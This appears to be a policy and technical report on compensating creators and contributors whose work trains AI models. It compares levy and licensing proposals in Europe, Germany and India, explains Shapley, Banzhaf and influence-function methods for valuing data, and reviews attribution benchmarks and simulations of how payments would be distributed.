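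The larger part of the money would go through collecting societies to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors could not sign away their claim, even if a publisher asked them to. A "significant, fixed share" would go to institutions that look after public knowledge, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. An archive that keeps recordings of a dialect could therefore receive money even though nobody owns the dialect, which would not be possible if the fund paid only copyright owners. Open Future has not settled the size of either share, though both percentages matter a great deal. Its 2025 version of the idea, *Beyond AI and copyright*, would also have paid for public AI systems.

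Under this arrangement, owners would lose some control over their work, because they could keep it out of training only by putting it behind a paywall or some other barrier. That suits a financial newspaper much better than a village that publishes its oral history online for relatives abroad. The village would have to choose between hiding the stories and letting developers use them.

One advantage of a flat percentage over licences and per-page charges is that developers pay no more when they add another community's text, so they have no financial reason to leave it out. They also have no financial reason to add it, so any effect on the data mix must come from how the fund spends its money.

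Open Future's scheme exempts research and the release of open-source models until somebody sells access to them. It also excludes retrieval, so publishers could keep negotiating over that. Revenue from model access is easy to identify when a company sells subscriptions, but harder when it shows a model's answer above its search results and earns money from the advertisements beside it. Open Future leaves open how to count "deemed model access", which presumably covers cases like this.

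Open Future's plan came after Mistral, the French AI developer, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. A levy could suit Mistral because it would replace thousands of possible negotiations and lawsuits with one predictable bill. If the charge were a percentage of European revenue, Mistral's larger American rivals would also pay most of it.

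### Germany's charge on output

Germany's proposal is the closest to having government backing, though the government has not published the paper setting it out. The news agency dpa reported its main terms on 27 November. AI providers would pay when their systems generate text, music, video or other content that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in the result. Owners would not have to prove that a developer used their work, as they must when they sue over training. They can usually prove this only when the model's output resembles the work.

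The problem then becomes deciding which AI outputs compete with human work. Cornelißen thinks an advertising text or a generated picture plausibly does, but finds it completely unclear whether computer code or a list of software tests does. The answer matters a lot for revenue, since programming is one of the main things companies pay AI providers for.

Only rightsholders who release their work for training at no charge would share in the money. Others could object and negotiate their own licences. A large news group would probably try to negotiate a licence, while a poet, whom AI companies are unlikely to approach, has little to lose by releasing her work. If owners divided this way, developers could use small owners' work freely but would have to pay extra for the big archives. That could shift the training data a little towards small owners' work, although developers can afford the archives.

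Collecting societies would gain too, because they deduct their administrative costs from what they distribute. Robert Staats, a director of VG Wort, the German collecting society for authors and publishers, outlined a similar right in November 2025 as his personal opinion. A few months later, GEMA asked parliament to include output in any payment scheme. Cornelißen found no evidence that the government took the idea from them. The government itself warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

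Other governments support Germany's push for new copyright rules, but reports differ on how many. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) counted Germany and 10 others on 17 November. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) counted 14 besides Germany, including France, Poland and Spain, when culture ministers met in Brussels three days later. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) gave a total of 13 in December. These reports all concern a general demand for EU legislation, so they don't show that a dozen or more governments want to charge for AI output.

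The Commission's consultation closed on 3 November, the deadline reported in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission plans to propose a package of laws that touches on copyright in the second quarter of 2027. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it, so European creators are unlikely to receive money from such a scheme soon.

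### India's mandatory licence

The Indian committee, led by the government's industry department, published its working paper in December 2025. It proposed that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and that owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties linked to their revenue. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* approves of basing the charge on revenue rather than on training. However, it objects that the money would reach only registered rightsholders, through collecting societies, and that the plan ignores the wider stock of shared information.

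Registration would probably exclude many of the same kinds of people that the US copyright registration requirement excluded from the Bartz settlement. A Hindi film studio will register its scripts, but a woman who posts Santali folk songs on a video site probably won't. Even if she did, she might not count as the owner of a traditional song.

Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 and still had not prepared it in October. The July court ruling has made a royalty politically harder to introduce. Developers might have accepted one in exchange for legal certainty, but a judge has now provisionally given them the right to train without paying. The working paper left open whether existing law already allowed that.

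### A fund without individual claims

Creative Commons suggests a levy that would finance a "general open information ecosystem fund" and give nobody an individual right to payment. It describes the idea in a single line, so most of the design is missing. Leaving out individual claims is deliberate, and would save the work of finding authors and checking who owns what. The fund could, for example, pay to transcribe thirty years of radio broadcasts in a language with few written texts.

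The drawback is that contributors could not go to court if the fund spent all its money on well-connected institutions in Brussels, because they would have no individual claims to enforce. Who benefits would depend on who runs the fund and what its rules require, so a designer would need to write the intended beneficiaries into those rules from the start.

### Paying only for lost profits

In Gans's model, if a developer can realistically negotiate with the owners of the content it wants, society is better off giving those owners copyright protection than giving them none. Negotiation is impractical for very large models, and whether protection is better then depends on how badly the AI harms the owners and how much their content improves it. Gans shows that another rule can do better than the usual copyright regimes in that case. Under this rule, the developer can train freely but must compensate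 owners who can show that they lost profits.

If a small company's annual profits from Swahili phrasebooks fall from $50,000 to $30,000 because customers now ask a chatbot, the developer owes it $20,000 a year under this rule. The company must first prove that the chatbot, and not a cheaper phrasebook, caused the fall. An editor of the Swahili Wikipedia has no profits to lose, so she receives nothing, even if the model learned most of its Swahili from her articles.

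Compensating contributors for their losses makes sense if the purpose is to keep people producing work for a living. It fits badly with the argument that contributors deserve a reward for what they supplied, and it gives very little to communities whose writing was never commercial. Proving the cause of a loss would also be expensive, which favours bigger companies.

### The objection that payment would slow AI down

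In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that governments should let profitable AI products develop before introducing mandatory fees. He says early fees could reduce innovation so much that creators end up with nothing to share. He also warns that companies will move to countries with looser rules. Meta funded the study, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank.

Biga estimates that unrestricted text and data mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035. In his central scenario, the current opt-out system preserves €942 billion of that, compared with a system in which developers need permission first. These figures can't be used to estimate the cost of a levy, because they compare two systems of permission. Biga's main objection to requiring permission first is that too many owners could each block a project, which is an argument for a levy because it gives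 no owner a veto. His warning about relocation also applies more strongly to limits on training than to a charge on European sales.

The claim about timing does apply to a levy, but it would have been more persuasive a few years ago, when AI companies had little revenue. A levy set as a percentage of revenue also takes little from a company that earns little. At 1%, a start-up with sales of $2 million would pay $20,000. Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices, as Cornelißen expects, including customers in the communities that the fund is supposed to help.

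### Whether authors would get the money

Most of these schemes refer to rightsholders, but contributors often don't hold the rights to their work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a paper on this problem by Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law in Amsterdam. Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value of AI, but she disputes the claim that paying copyright owners for training fulfils creators' human rights.

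The European Parliament came close to that claim in March 2026, when it called widespread copyright violations by AI companies a "clear violation of creators' fundamental rights" in a resolution on AI. Izyumenko points out that the main international treaty on economic, social and cultural rights protects a person's interests in work "of which [she or] he is the author". For a song, that right belongs to the human being who wrote it. She can sell her copyright, however, and often has to transfer it to a label or publisher to have a career. Stronger copyright may therefore bring the label more money without changing what she earns.

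She tests two remedies, a general levy on AI to support culture and a legal right to payment that the creator keeps after the copyright passes to someone else, and finds a weakness in each.

Some difficulties with each remedy are fairly clear without the human rights analysis. A cultural fund can spend its money on young film-makers while an elderly novelist whose books are in the training data gets nothing. If the right to payment stays with the creator, the novelist does get paid, but each payment may be tiny, and someone has to find her. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, observe that most web pages contain no machine-readable record of who wrote them, and that a name alone would not be enough to know where to send the money.

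The legal scholar Christophe Geiger would replace the EU's opt-out with a statutory payment that goes directly to authors. According to infojustice, he bases this on existing European schemes that let people use works in return for payment, some of which split the money equally between authors and producers. Open Future's unwaivable claim and guaranteed share are also meant to get money to authors. Both proposals seem better for authors than India's licence, at least if the share is large enough to notice.

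A law that made collective management compulsory would also spare collecting societies some paperwork, because it would cover rightsholders who had not signed a supplementary agreement. In the Munich judgment, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the claimant relied on such agreements, in which composers and music publishers had transferred to it their exclusive AI rights, including rights over training and output, but it had no agreement of this kind with one composer.

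Paying authors still leaves out contributors who are not legally authors. A rater who judged 10,000 chatbot answers usually owns no copyright in those judgements. Forum users generally do own what they post, but few belong to a collecting society. Unless the law requires the societies to look for these users, their share is likely to go to existing members.

### What the training text would cost to write

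A government that wants a fund has to decide how big it should be. Kandpal and Raffel approach this by asking what a developer would have to pay people to write a new training set as large as the one it used.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately choose assumptions that keep their cost estimate low. They assume that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, 1,000 words cost about $2.14, a 70,000-word novel about $150, and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. They then compare the result with the cost of training, which includes hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

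The paper compares the cost of paying people to write the training text with the cost of training for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The text would have cost more in every case, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4. It was about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, and this is well above the range given in the paper's summary. Many recent training sets would have cost over $10 billion to write.

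The true cost of writing is surely higher. Under the same assumptions, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. But the cost of replacing a text doesn't measure its worth to a developer. In this calculation, a million words of near-identical hotel descriptions cost the same as a million words of Wolof folktales. Most of the authors also had other reasons to write and had often already earned something from their work.

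Kandpal and Raffel discuss a more basic objection. A software engineer who reads a helpful blog post, makes her company's program faster and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share. If training a model is like reading, developers owe nothing for the labour behind the text either. The comparison is weaker for a commercial product that is trained on everyone's posts and then answers the questions that used to bring readers to the blogger. The objection is still a fair reason not to treat the whole replacement cost as a debt.

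Kandpal and Raffel estimated that the cost of training sets exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten organisations they examined, and exceeded the entire annual revenue of three. If developers had to pay that much in a single payment in advance, only the richest could train a large model, and the others would depend on them. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties instead, which a developer pays as it earns.

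### How much a 1% levy would raise

The yearly payment to each person follows from a short formula:

payment per claimant = levy rate × revenue covered × share left for claimants ÷ number of claimants

In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (current sales projected over a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. A 1% levy on that sum would raise $1 billion a year before costs. That would pay $1,000 each to one million claimants, $100 each to ten million, or $10 each to 100 million.

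At this rate, the fund would need more than ten years to pay for one training set of five trillion words at the wages Kandpal and Raffel use. If it instead divided one year's money equally among the words in a ten-trillion-word training set, a novelist would receive $7 and a blogger would receive 20 cents for a 2,000-word post, which is less than the cost of sending it.

A European levy covers only European revenue. If a fifth of the $100 billion comes from the EU, a 1% levy would raise $200 million, or $180 million if administration costs take a tenth. Suppose the fund follows Open Future's plan and gives 70% to creators and rightsholders, with half of that reserved for authors and performers. Authors and performers would then share $63 million, or $63 each if a million people claimed. Raising each payment to $3,000, roughly what the Bartz settlement paid per book, would require a levy of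 almost half of the two companies' European revenue.

The remaining 30% in this example, $54 million a year, would go as pooled money to libraries, archives, museums, open projects and public media.

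## Measuring how much each contribution mattered

Dividing a fund according to how much each person's data helped requires measuring that help. Data valuation measures it for the model as a whole, which suits a fund that pays out once a year. Training data attribution estimates which training data caused one particular output, such as an answer or a song, so it suits a royalty on each output.

Measuring how much a person's data mattered requires comparing the developer's model with the one the developer would have had if that data had been missing. Researchers either train that second model or estimate how it would have turned out.

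### Three ways to value a contributor

Let N be the set of n contributors who supply data, and let S be any group of them. The utility function v(S) is the score of a model trained only on S's data, usually the share of test questions it answers correctly. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a game in which the contributors are the players and the model's test performance is the payoff.

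The simplest measure is the drop in the score when one contributor, i, leaves:

leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This measure is high for someone whose data nobody else can replace, and zero for anyone whose data somebody else also holds. Each of the hundred people with the same router instructions would therefore get zero.

*Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, uses a measure that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out what a team earns. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and note how much the score rises when i joins. Her Shapley value is the average rise over all the orders in which people could join:

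Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. |S| is the number of people in the group, and n! is the number of orders in which n people can join. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the people in S, and no one else, join before i. Someone with replaceable data still earns something, because in some orders she joins before anyone who could replace her.

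Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions at once. The values add up to the full score, equal contributions get equal values, data that never changes the score gets nothing, and a contribution's values on two separate tests add up to its value on both together. The first condition lets a fund pay out exactly the money it has.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, uses the same rises in the score but counts every group equally:

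Banzhaf value of i = Σ [ 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value is the average rise in score when contributor i joins a group picked by tossing a coin for each of the other contributors. With many contributors, nearly all these groups contain about half of them, so the value is high for data that helps a half-complete collection. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) recommends it because it is less sensitive to the noise that can make two training runs on the same data give different scores. The values don't generally add up to the full score, so a fund would have to rescale them.

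### An example with three contributors

Suppose contributors A and B each hold a copy of the same English news archive, and C holds an archive in Yoruba. A test has 100 questions, 80 about the news and 20 about Yoruba subjects. A model trained on A's data, B's data or both gets the 80 news questions right, and adding C's data gets it the other 20.

If A or B leaves, the other's copy remains and the score stays at 100. If C leaves, the score falls to 80. The leave-one-out values are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C. A fund that paid in proportion to these values would give C everything, even though the model would lose 80 points without the news archive.

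A contributor's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across the six possible orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 80 points each time. In the other three, B has already supplied the archive, so A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 40. B's is also 40, and C's is 20 because C adds 20 points in every order.

The Banzhaf values happen to be the same here, but the two measures differ if a fourth contributor, D, adds another copy of the news archive. A, B and D then each have a Shapley value of about 26.7 and a Banzhaf value of 20, while C stays at 20 under both. The Banzhaf values now add up to 80, compared with 100 for the Shapley values.

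If there are again three contributors, but the test has 98 questions about the news and two about Yoruba subjects, the Shapley values become 49, 49 and 2, even though nobody's data has changed. C's payment from a $1 million fund falls from $200,000 to $20,000. If the test had no Yoruba questions, C would get nothing under any of the three formulas.

Whoever writes the test therefore decides whose data counts. Zou told Stanford HAI, in *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), that there is "only one way to split the bonus where everyone is happy", but this is true only if everyone has already agreed on the test, and C has good reason to object to the second one. Zou accepts that value depends on the task. In his example, blood sugar readings are worth more than blood pressure readings for predicting diabetes, but the order might reverse for heart disease.

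The choice of test can also favour people who are underrepresented in the data. Ghorbani and Zou valued a face recognition system's training images by their contribution to its performance on the people it was actually used on, who were more varied than the people in those images. Images of women and minorities had the highest Shapley values, and images of white men had the lowest. The ranking would probably have been quite different on a test made up mostly of white men.

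Factual tests are the easy case, because most factual questions have a right answer. But if a test includes a question about how to politely turn down an aunt's invitation, someone has to decide which community's answer to mark as correct. Data from communities that would answer differently could then have a negative value.

### Why exact values are out of reach

With n contributors there are 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, and computing an exact Shapley or Banzhaf value can require training a separate model for each group. That means up to eight models for three contributors, about a million for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. Leave-one-out requires far fewer models, one per contributor plus the full model, but using it to value the books in the Bartz settlement would still mean training nearly half a million.

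One way to reduce the training needed is to try only a random sample of groups, as Ghorbani and Zou did with small models. Sampling can still take a lot of training. According to *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024), a project called Datamodels trained more than 100,000 networks. No developer will train that many large language models. Another way is to have fewer contributors. Ten publishers make only 1,024 groups, but the scheme then measures only how much each publisher contributed, not how much each of its authors did.

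### Estimating influence from a finished model

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out value without retraining the model. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. The gradient of a text is how much the loss on that text would change if each parameter changed slightly. When a training document and a model's answer have similar gradients, adjusting the parameters to fit the document also makes the answer more likely, so the document probably contributed to the answer.

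The full formula adds a correction:

influence of document z on answer q = (gradient of q) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. Some parameters would hardly shift if one document were removed, because the rest of the training data holds them in place. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives those parameters less weight.

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Simple gradient methods leave it out and compare the two gradients directly. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate it one layer at a time, while TRAK, TrackStar and LoGra compress the gradients first. Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2024 that storing compressed gradients for 60 billion training sequences would take about a petabyte. Computing them would cost about as much as pretraining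 the model. A large AI company could afford that, but Cheng and colleagues warned that nobody knew how much the compression would reduce accuracy on the largest models.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the formula itself. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small adjustment would lower the loss, but developers usually stop before that. The standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the leave-one-out value. The leave-one-out value of a single document is also unstable, because it depends on random choices made during training, such as the order of the documents.

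A developer can instead compute values while it trains the model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for Shapley values. Training consists of many small steps, each on a batch of documents. At every step, the method uses gradients to work out how much each document in the batch improved the model's performance on a validation set, a collection of test material. A document's value is the total over all the steps. The most efficient version adds almost nothing to the training time, and the values describe the actual model that the developer will sell.

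The drawback is that the validation set has to exist before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. In a payment scheme, the developer would therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts before anyone had used the model. If Yoruba speakers complained afterwards that the validation set contained no Yoruba, the developer could not simply rerun the calculation with a set that included it.

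To test a shortcut, researchers compare it with real retraining on a small model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each trained on half of the text. For each version, the researchers add up the estimated influence of the text it kept and use the total to predict how well it will do. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the 100 versions, which is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and 0 if the estimates did not help predict the ranking.

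### Why resemblance doesn't show causation

Searching the training data for texts that resemble the output takes the least computation. A method called BM25 matches words and gives rare words more weight. Other methods turn each text into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, then compare the lists. None of these methods requires gradients, and some don't need access to the model.

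However, resemblance is poor evidence that a text caused an output. Suppose a model quotes a proverb it learned from hundreds of web pages, and a folklorist's blog contains it word for word. The blog will rank near the top of a search, but the model would have given the same answer without it. A text can also influence an output without resembling it. For example, a model may have learned about a custom mainly from accounts in another language, which share hardly any words with its English answer.

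Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test around this problem in *DataDignity*. Lanier is the computer scientist who argued for paying contributors in 2013. The team invented 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people and things that don't exist and trained language models on them. They also wrote decoys, which kept an article's topic, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it. A search for resemblance is likely to rank a decoy highly, even though the decoy can't have supplied the answer. Their own method does better, but they still recommend using its results to help a human auditor, not to assign legal or causal responsibility automatically.

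### A royalty based on Shapley values

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turn these measurements into a payment. There is no right answer to "paint me a harbour at dusk", so they can't use a test score as the utility function. They use the likelihood of the output instead. If a user generates a picture x, the utility of a group S is

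v(S) = log [ probability of x from a model trained on S's data ÷ probability of x from a model trained only on public-domain data ]

If the group's data makes the picture eight times as likely, the utility is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. These utilities determine each copyright owner's Shapley value. Negative values become zero, and each owner's royalty share is then her value divided by the sum of all the values. Suppose three owners have values of 3, 1 and −1, and the user pays $1, of which the developer keeps 60 cents. The owners then receive 30 cents, 10 cents and nothing.

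An AI company with millions of sales a day could measure how much each contribution mattered to a small random sample of outputs and divide the day's revenue accordingly.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on paintings, logos and text. For text, they further trained a language model of 410 million parameters on different combinations of five collections. When the output was the abstract of a medical paper, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, as it should. EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with a lot of non-English text, had a negative value. That seems fair for an English medical abstract, but if most paying users want English text, the owners of collections in other languages would rarely earn a royalty, even if the model relies heavily on those collections when someone writes in Hungarian.

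Wang and colleagues' logo experiment shows a flaw in the division step. The four data owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the model generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not in any owner's data. The four shares came out nearly equal, which the researchers take as a sign that the method avoids lopsided payments. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the four companies would split the money for a picture that drew little on any of their data. A scheme could send such payments to a common pool instead.

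They also suggest setting the developer's share by treating the developer as one more player, without whom every group scores zero. In the example of A, B and C, the developer would then get about 63 of the 100 points, C would get 10, and A and B about 13 each. C loses half of her former value, while A and B each lose two-thirds of theirs, because the developer needs only one of them, so duplicate data increases the developer's share.

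The scheme needs a model for each combination of data owners. Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a handful of owners, and say that very small sources would receive minimal and possibly noisy royalties. The owners would therefore be publishers, record labels and platforms. The method also assumes that owners are honest, although they could gain by copying or splitting their data.

### A royalty for generated music

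*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapts a system that already pays musicians. YouTube's Content ID software checks uploaded videos for copyrighted music and can direct a video's revenue to the music's owner. A generated song usually contains no recording to match, so the paper replaces matching with an estimate of the training music's causal influence on the song.

Under their scheme, the AI music company pools its income from subscriptions, advertisements and licences, and records how often people play or license each generated piece. It then estimates each training piece's influence on each generated piece, defined as how much the generated piece's log-likelihood would have fallen if the training piece had been missing. It multiplies that influence by how much people used the generated piece, and pays the owners accordingly.

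Using the logarithm lets the company work out royalties for part of a generated song, such as eight bars used by a film-maker. The models write music one event at a time, such as a note or a change of instrument, and the log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its events. The influence of a training piece on a passage is therefore the sum of its influences on those events.

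Deng and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining for two models, one trained on 5,000 pieces of piano music and the other on 28,000 pieces taken from pop songs. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.41 with LoGra, the better of the two influence methods they used, and 0.30 and 0.37 with TRAK. Three measures of musical similarity, tried on the pop songs, had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07, close to what guessing would give.

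The few most influential pieces also sounded similar to the generated song, but for most of the rest, similarity and influence did not match. Some pieces strongly influenced the song without sounding like it, and Deng and colleagues call these "hidden influencers". When they retrained the model without such pieces, it became less likely to produce the song. Composers of these pieces would earn a royalty under this scheme but would probably lose a copyright lawsuit, because courts look for resemblance.

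A correlation of 0.41 is much better than zero, but it is weak support for an individual payment. It also measures how well the method ranks whole groups of pieces, and the estimates for one composer's piece could be less accurate. The models wrote notes, like sheet music, while companies such as Suno generate sound directly. Deng and colleagues also aim for the leave-one-out value, so even a perfect version of their method would pay A and B nothing for their duplicate archives. Wang and colleagues chose Shapley values partly to avoid that.

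### How accurate attribution is on language models

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give a fair picture of what attribution can do now. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether different methods could find the training documents that support a statement. Li and colleagues used their invented encyclopedia. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts and varied how many documents stated each one. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained certain real facts.

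| Benchmark | Models | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | Share of the supporting documents that appear in the top 50 | 50% to 63% for the best method on each model; 24% to 31% for BM25 |
| Li and colleagues | Nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | How often a true source appears in the top ten | 52% on average; 77% for plain questions and 18% for indirect ones |
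| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Share of a fact's documents that rank at the top | EK-FAC: 70% with one document per fact, 45% with 50. TRAK: about 90%, then below 10% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 designs, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | Share of the top ten sentences that contain the fact | 35% at most |

The scores measure different things, so they don't show that one method beats another across benchmarks. The 52% also somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Li and colleagues trained their ranking system on thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for a commercial model. The best ordinary text search averaged 37%.

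The results of Yu and colleagues matter most for payment, because most things a model knows appear in many documents. They traced much of the trouble to how the usual methods add up a document's score. Suppose a document says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the model already gives the word "Warsaw" a probability of 99%. The standard gradient for a word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the one word that states the fact gets a weight of 0.01. Less predictable words unrelated to the fact get far more weight, and averaging over the whole document hides the contribution from "Warsaw".

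Yu and colleagues removed the "one minus the probability" factor and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document. These changes improved the average score of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one setting, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to all of them. They also tested the first change on an older set of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With EK-FAC, the model's accuracy fell by 46% after both changes, compared with 30% before, so the new method had found documents that mattered more.

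Attribution may therefore improve quite quickly, and a scheme that wrote one method into law in 2025 would already be out of date. Yu and colleagues still advise caution about using document scores to assign credit. The right number of words to keep varied between their tasks, and a real scheme would have no known answers to use in tuning that number.

The best method also depends on the test. BM25 did well in Yu and colleagues' test because the made-up names they used appeared in both the question and the right documents. It did badly in the test by Jiao and colleagues, who had swapped names in the supporting documents, such as Google for Microsoft, so that word matching would fail. A developer free to choose its own benchmark could probably justify whichever method it preferred.

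Sindlinger and colleagues examined the sentences the methods returned when they missed. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. Only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23", so a royalty based on these scores would pay people for writing such fragments. Some of the misses were reasonable, though. For a grammatical pattern such as "the boy hurt himself", the methods returned sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which may well have helped the model learn the pattern.

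The facts were also hard to trace to particular sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact. Its accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia was 17.3%, compared with 20.5% for the model trained on all the sentences. If removing all the obvious sources changes so little, there may be no small set of authors to pay, even with a perfect way to measure influence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation.

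All of these tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders couldn't test the commercial models this way, because the tests require the training data. Wührl and colleagues call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and add that people haven't agreed on what needs attributing. Nobody expects a source for "grass is green", but a claim from an investigative report clearly needs one.

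Norms are probably harder to trace than facts, and the little evidence there is supports this. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 toxic examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tried to identify which training data had made a model's answers toxic. On the largest model, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.37 when they added examples of an assistant politely refusing toxic requests, because the method often mistook the refusals for toxic material. The refusals resemble the toxic examples in subject and wording, but they train a model to do the opposite. A scheme that used such a method to pay people for a model's good conduct could end up paying those who wrote the toxic examples.

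## Who gains and who loses under each measure

Once each contributor has a value, a fund still has to convert the values into payments. Some values are negative, and the fund can hardly charge those people. Whoever runs the fund also has to decide whether to value people separately or in groups, and which test to use. These choices can shift a lot of money between contributors.

In 2019, Vincent and colleagues simulated payments based on leave-one-out values for ten real datasets. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. The index for US incomes was 39. When each person supplied one record, raising all the values until the lowest was zero made payments nearly equal. Replacing negative values with zero, or ignoring the minus signs, pushed the index to around 80 in some cases. On one income dataset, ignoring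 the minus signs gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

### Vincent and Hecht's experiments

In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, two of the same researchers, Vincent and Hecht (2023), later studied how the definition of value affects payments. They imagined a fund in which each person contributes one record. They used computer-generated data, split into batches of 200 records, and a simple model that sorted the records into two classes. A real dataset on forest types gave similar results.

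They valued the records with Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that lets the designer give more weight to small or large groups. Beta(16,1) roughly measures what a record adds to 25 others, and Beta(1,16) measures what it adds to about 175 others. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, which gives every group size the same weight.

Under Beta(16,1), the most helpful record had a value of 7.34 percentage points of accuracy. Under Beta(1,16), the highest value was only 0.7 percentage points, because a model that already has 175 records gains little from one more.

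The values were closer together under Beta(1,16), but the payments were more unequal. This can happen because a fixed fund pays according to relative values. If four people have values of 7, 5, 4 and 4, the first gets 35% of the money. If the values are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, and the fund replaces the negative one with zero, the first person gets 87.5%.

Raising all the values equally until the lowest is zero is gentler, but it makes the ratio between two people's payments depend on the worst contributor's value. If two people have values of 0.1 and 0.2 and the worst contributor has −0.1, the second person gets 1.5 times as much as the first. If someone with a value of −0.2 then joins, the ratio falls to 1.33, although neither person's data has changed.

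Increasing the number of classes from two to 16 lowered the highest value under Beta(16,1) from 7.34 to 2.90 and spread out the values under Beta(1,16). Changing the size of the test set made little difference.

Vincent and Hecht also simulated payments averaging $2,000 to US households. Very unequal payments could reduce income inequality about as much as a programme aimed at the poorer half, if the poorest households had the most valuable data. If the richest households had it, the same payments made inequality worse. Vincent and Hecht think the second case is more likely, because computer systems often work less well for marginalised people.

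### Why coalitions made payments more equal

In another experiment, contributors formed data coalitions, so that a model was trained on either all of a coalition's records or none. Payments stayed fairly equal when there were a few large coalitions, even under settings that produced very unequal individual payments. How values were converted into money also mattered less.

Averaging probably explains most of this. In a coalition of 100 people, helpful and harmful records partly cancel out, so the total is rarely negative and the fund has little to cut off at zero. Removing 100 records also changes the score more than removing one does, so random differences between training runs matter less. The calculation also takes less compute because there are fewer combinations to try.

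However, Vincent and Hecht's coalitions were all the same size and drew their members from the same artificial data, so they were bound to earn similar amounts. Grouping contributors by type, such as Yoruba speakers or English-language news publishers, should still make the measurements steadier, but these groups are not random samples of one population, so there is no reason to expect equal payments.

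A coalition also has to divide its money among its members. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) considers the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. Using it would bring back much of the work that coalitions avoid. Members could instead vote to share the money equally or spend it on a common project.

### What later work adds

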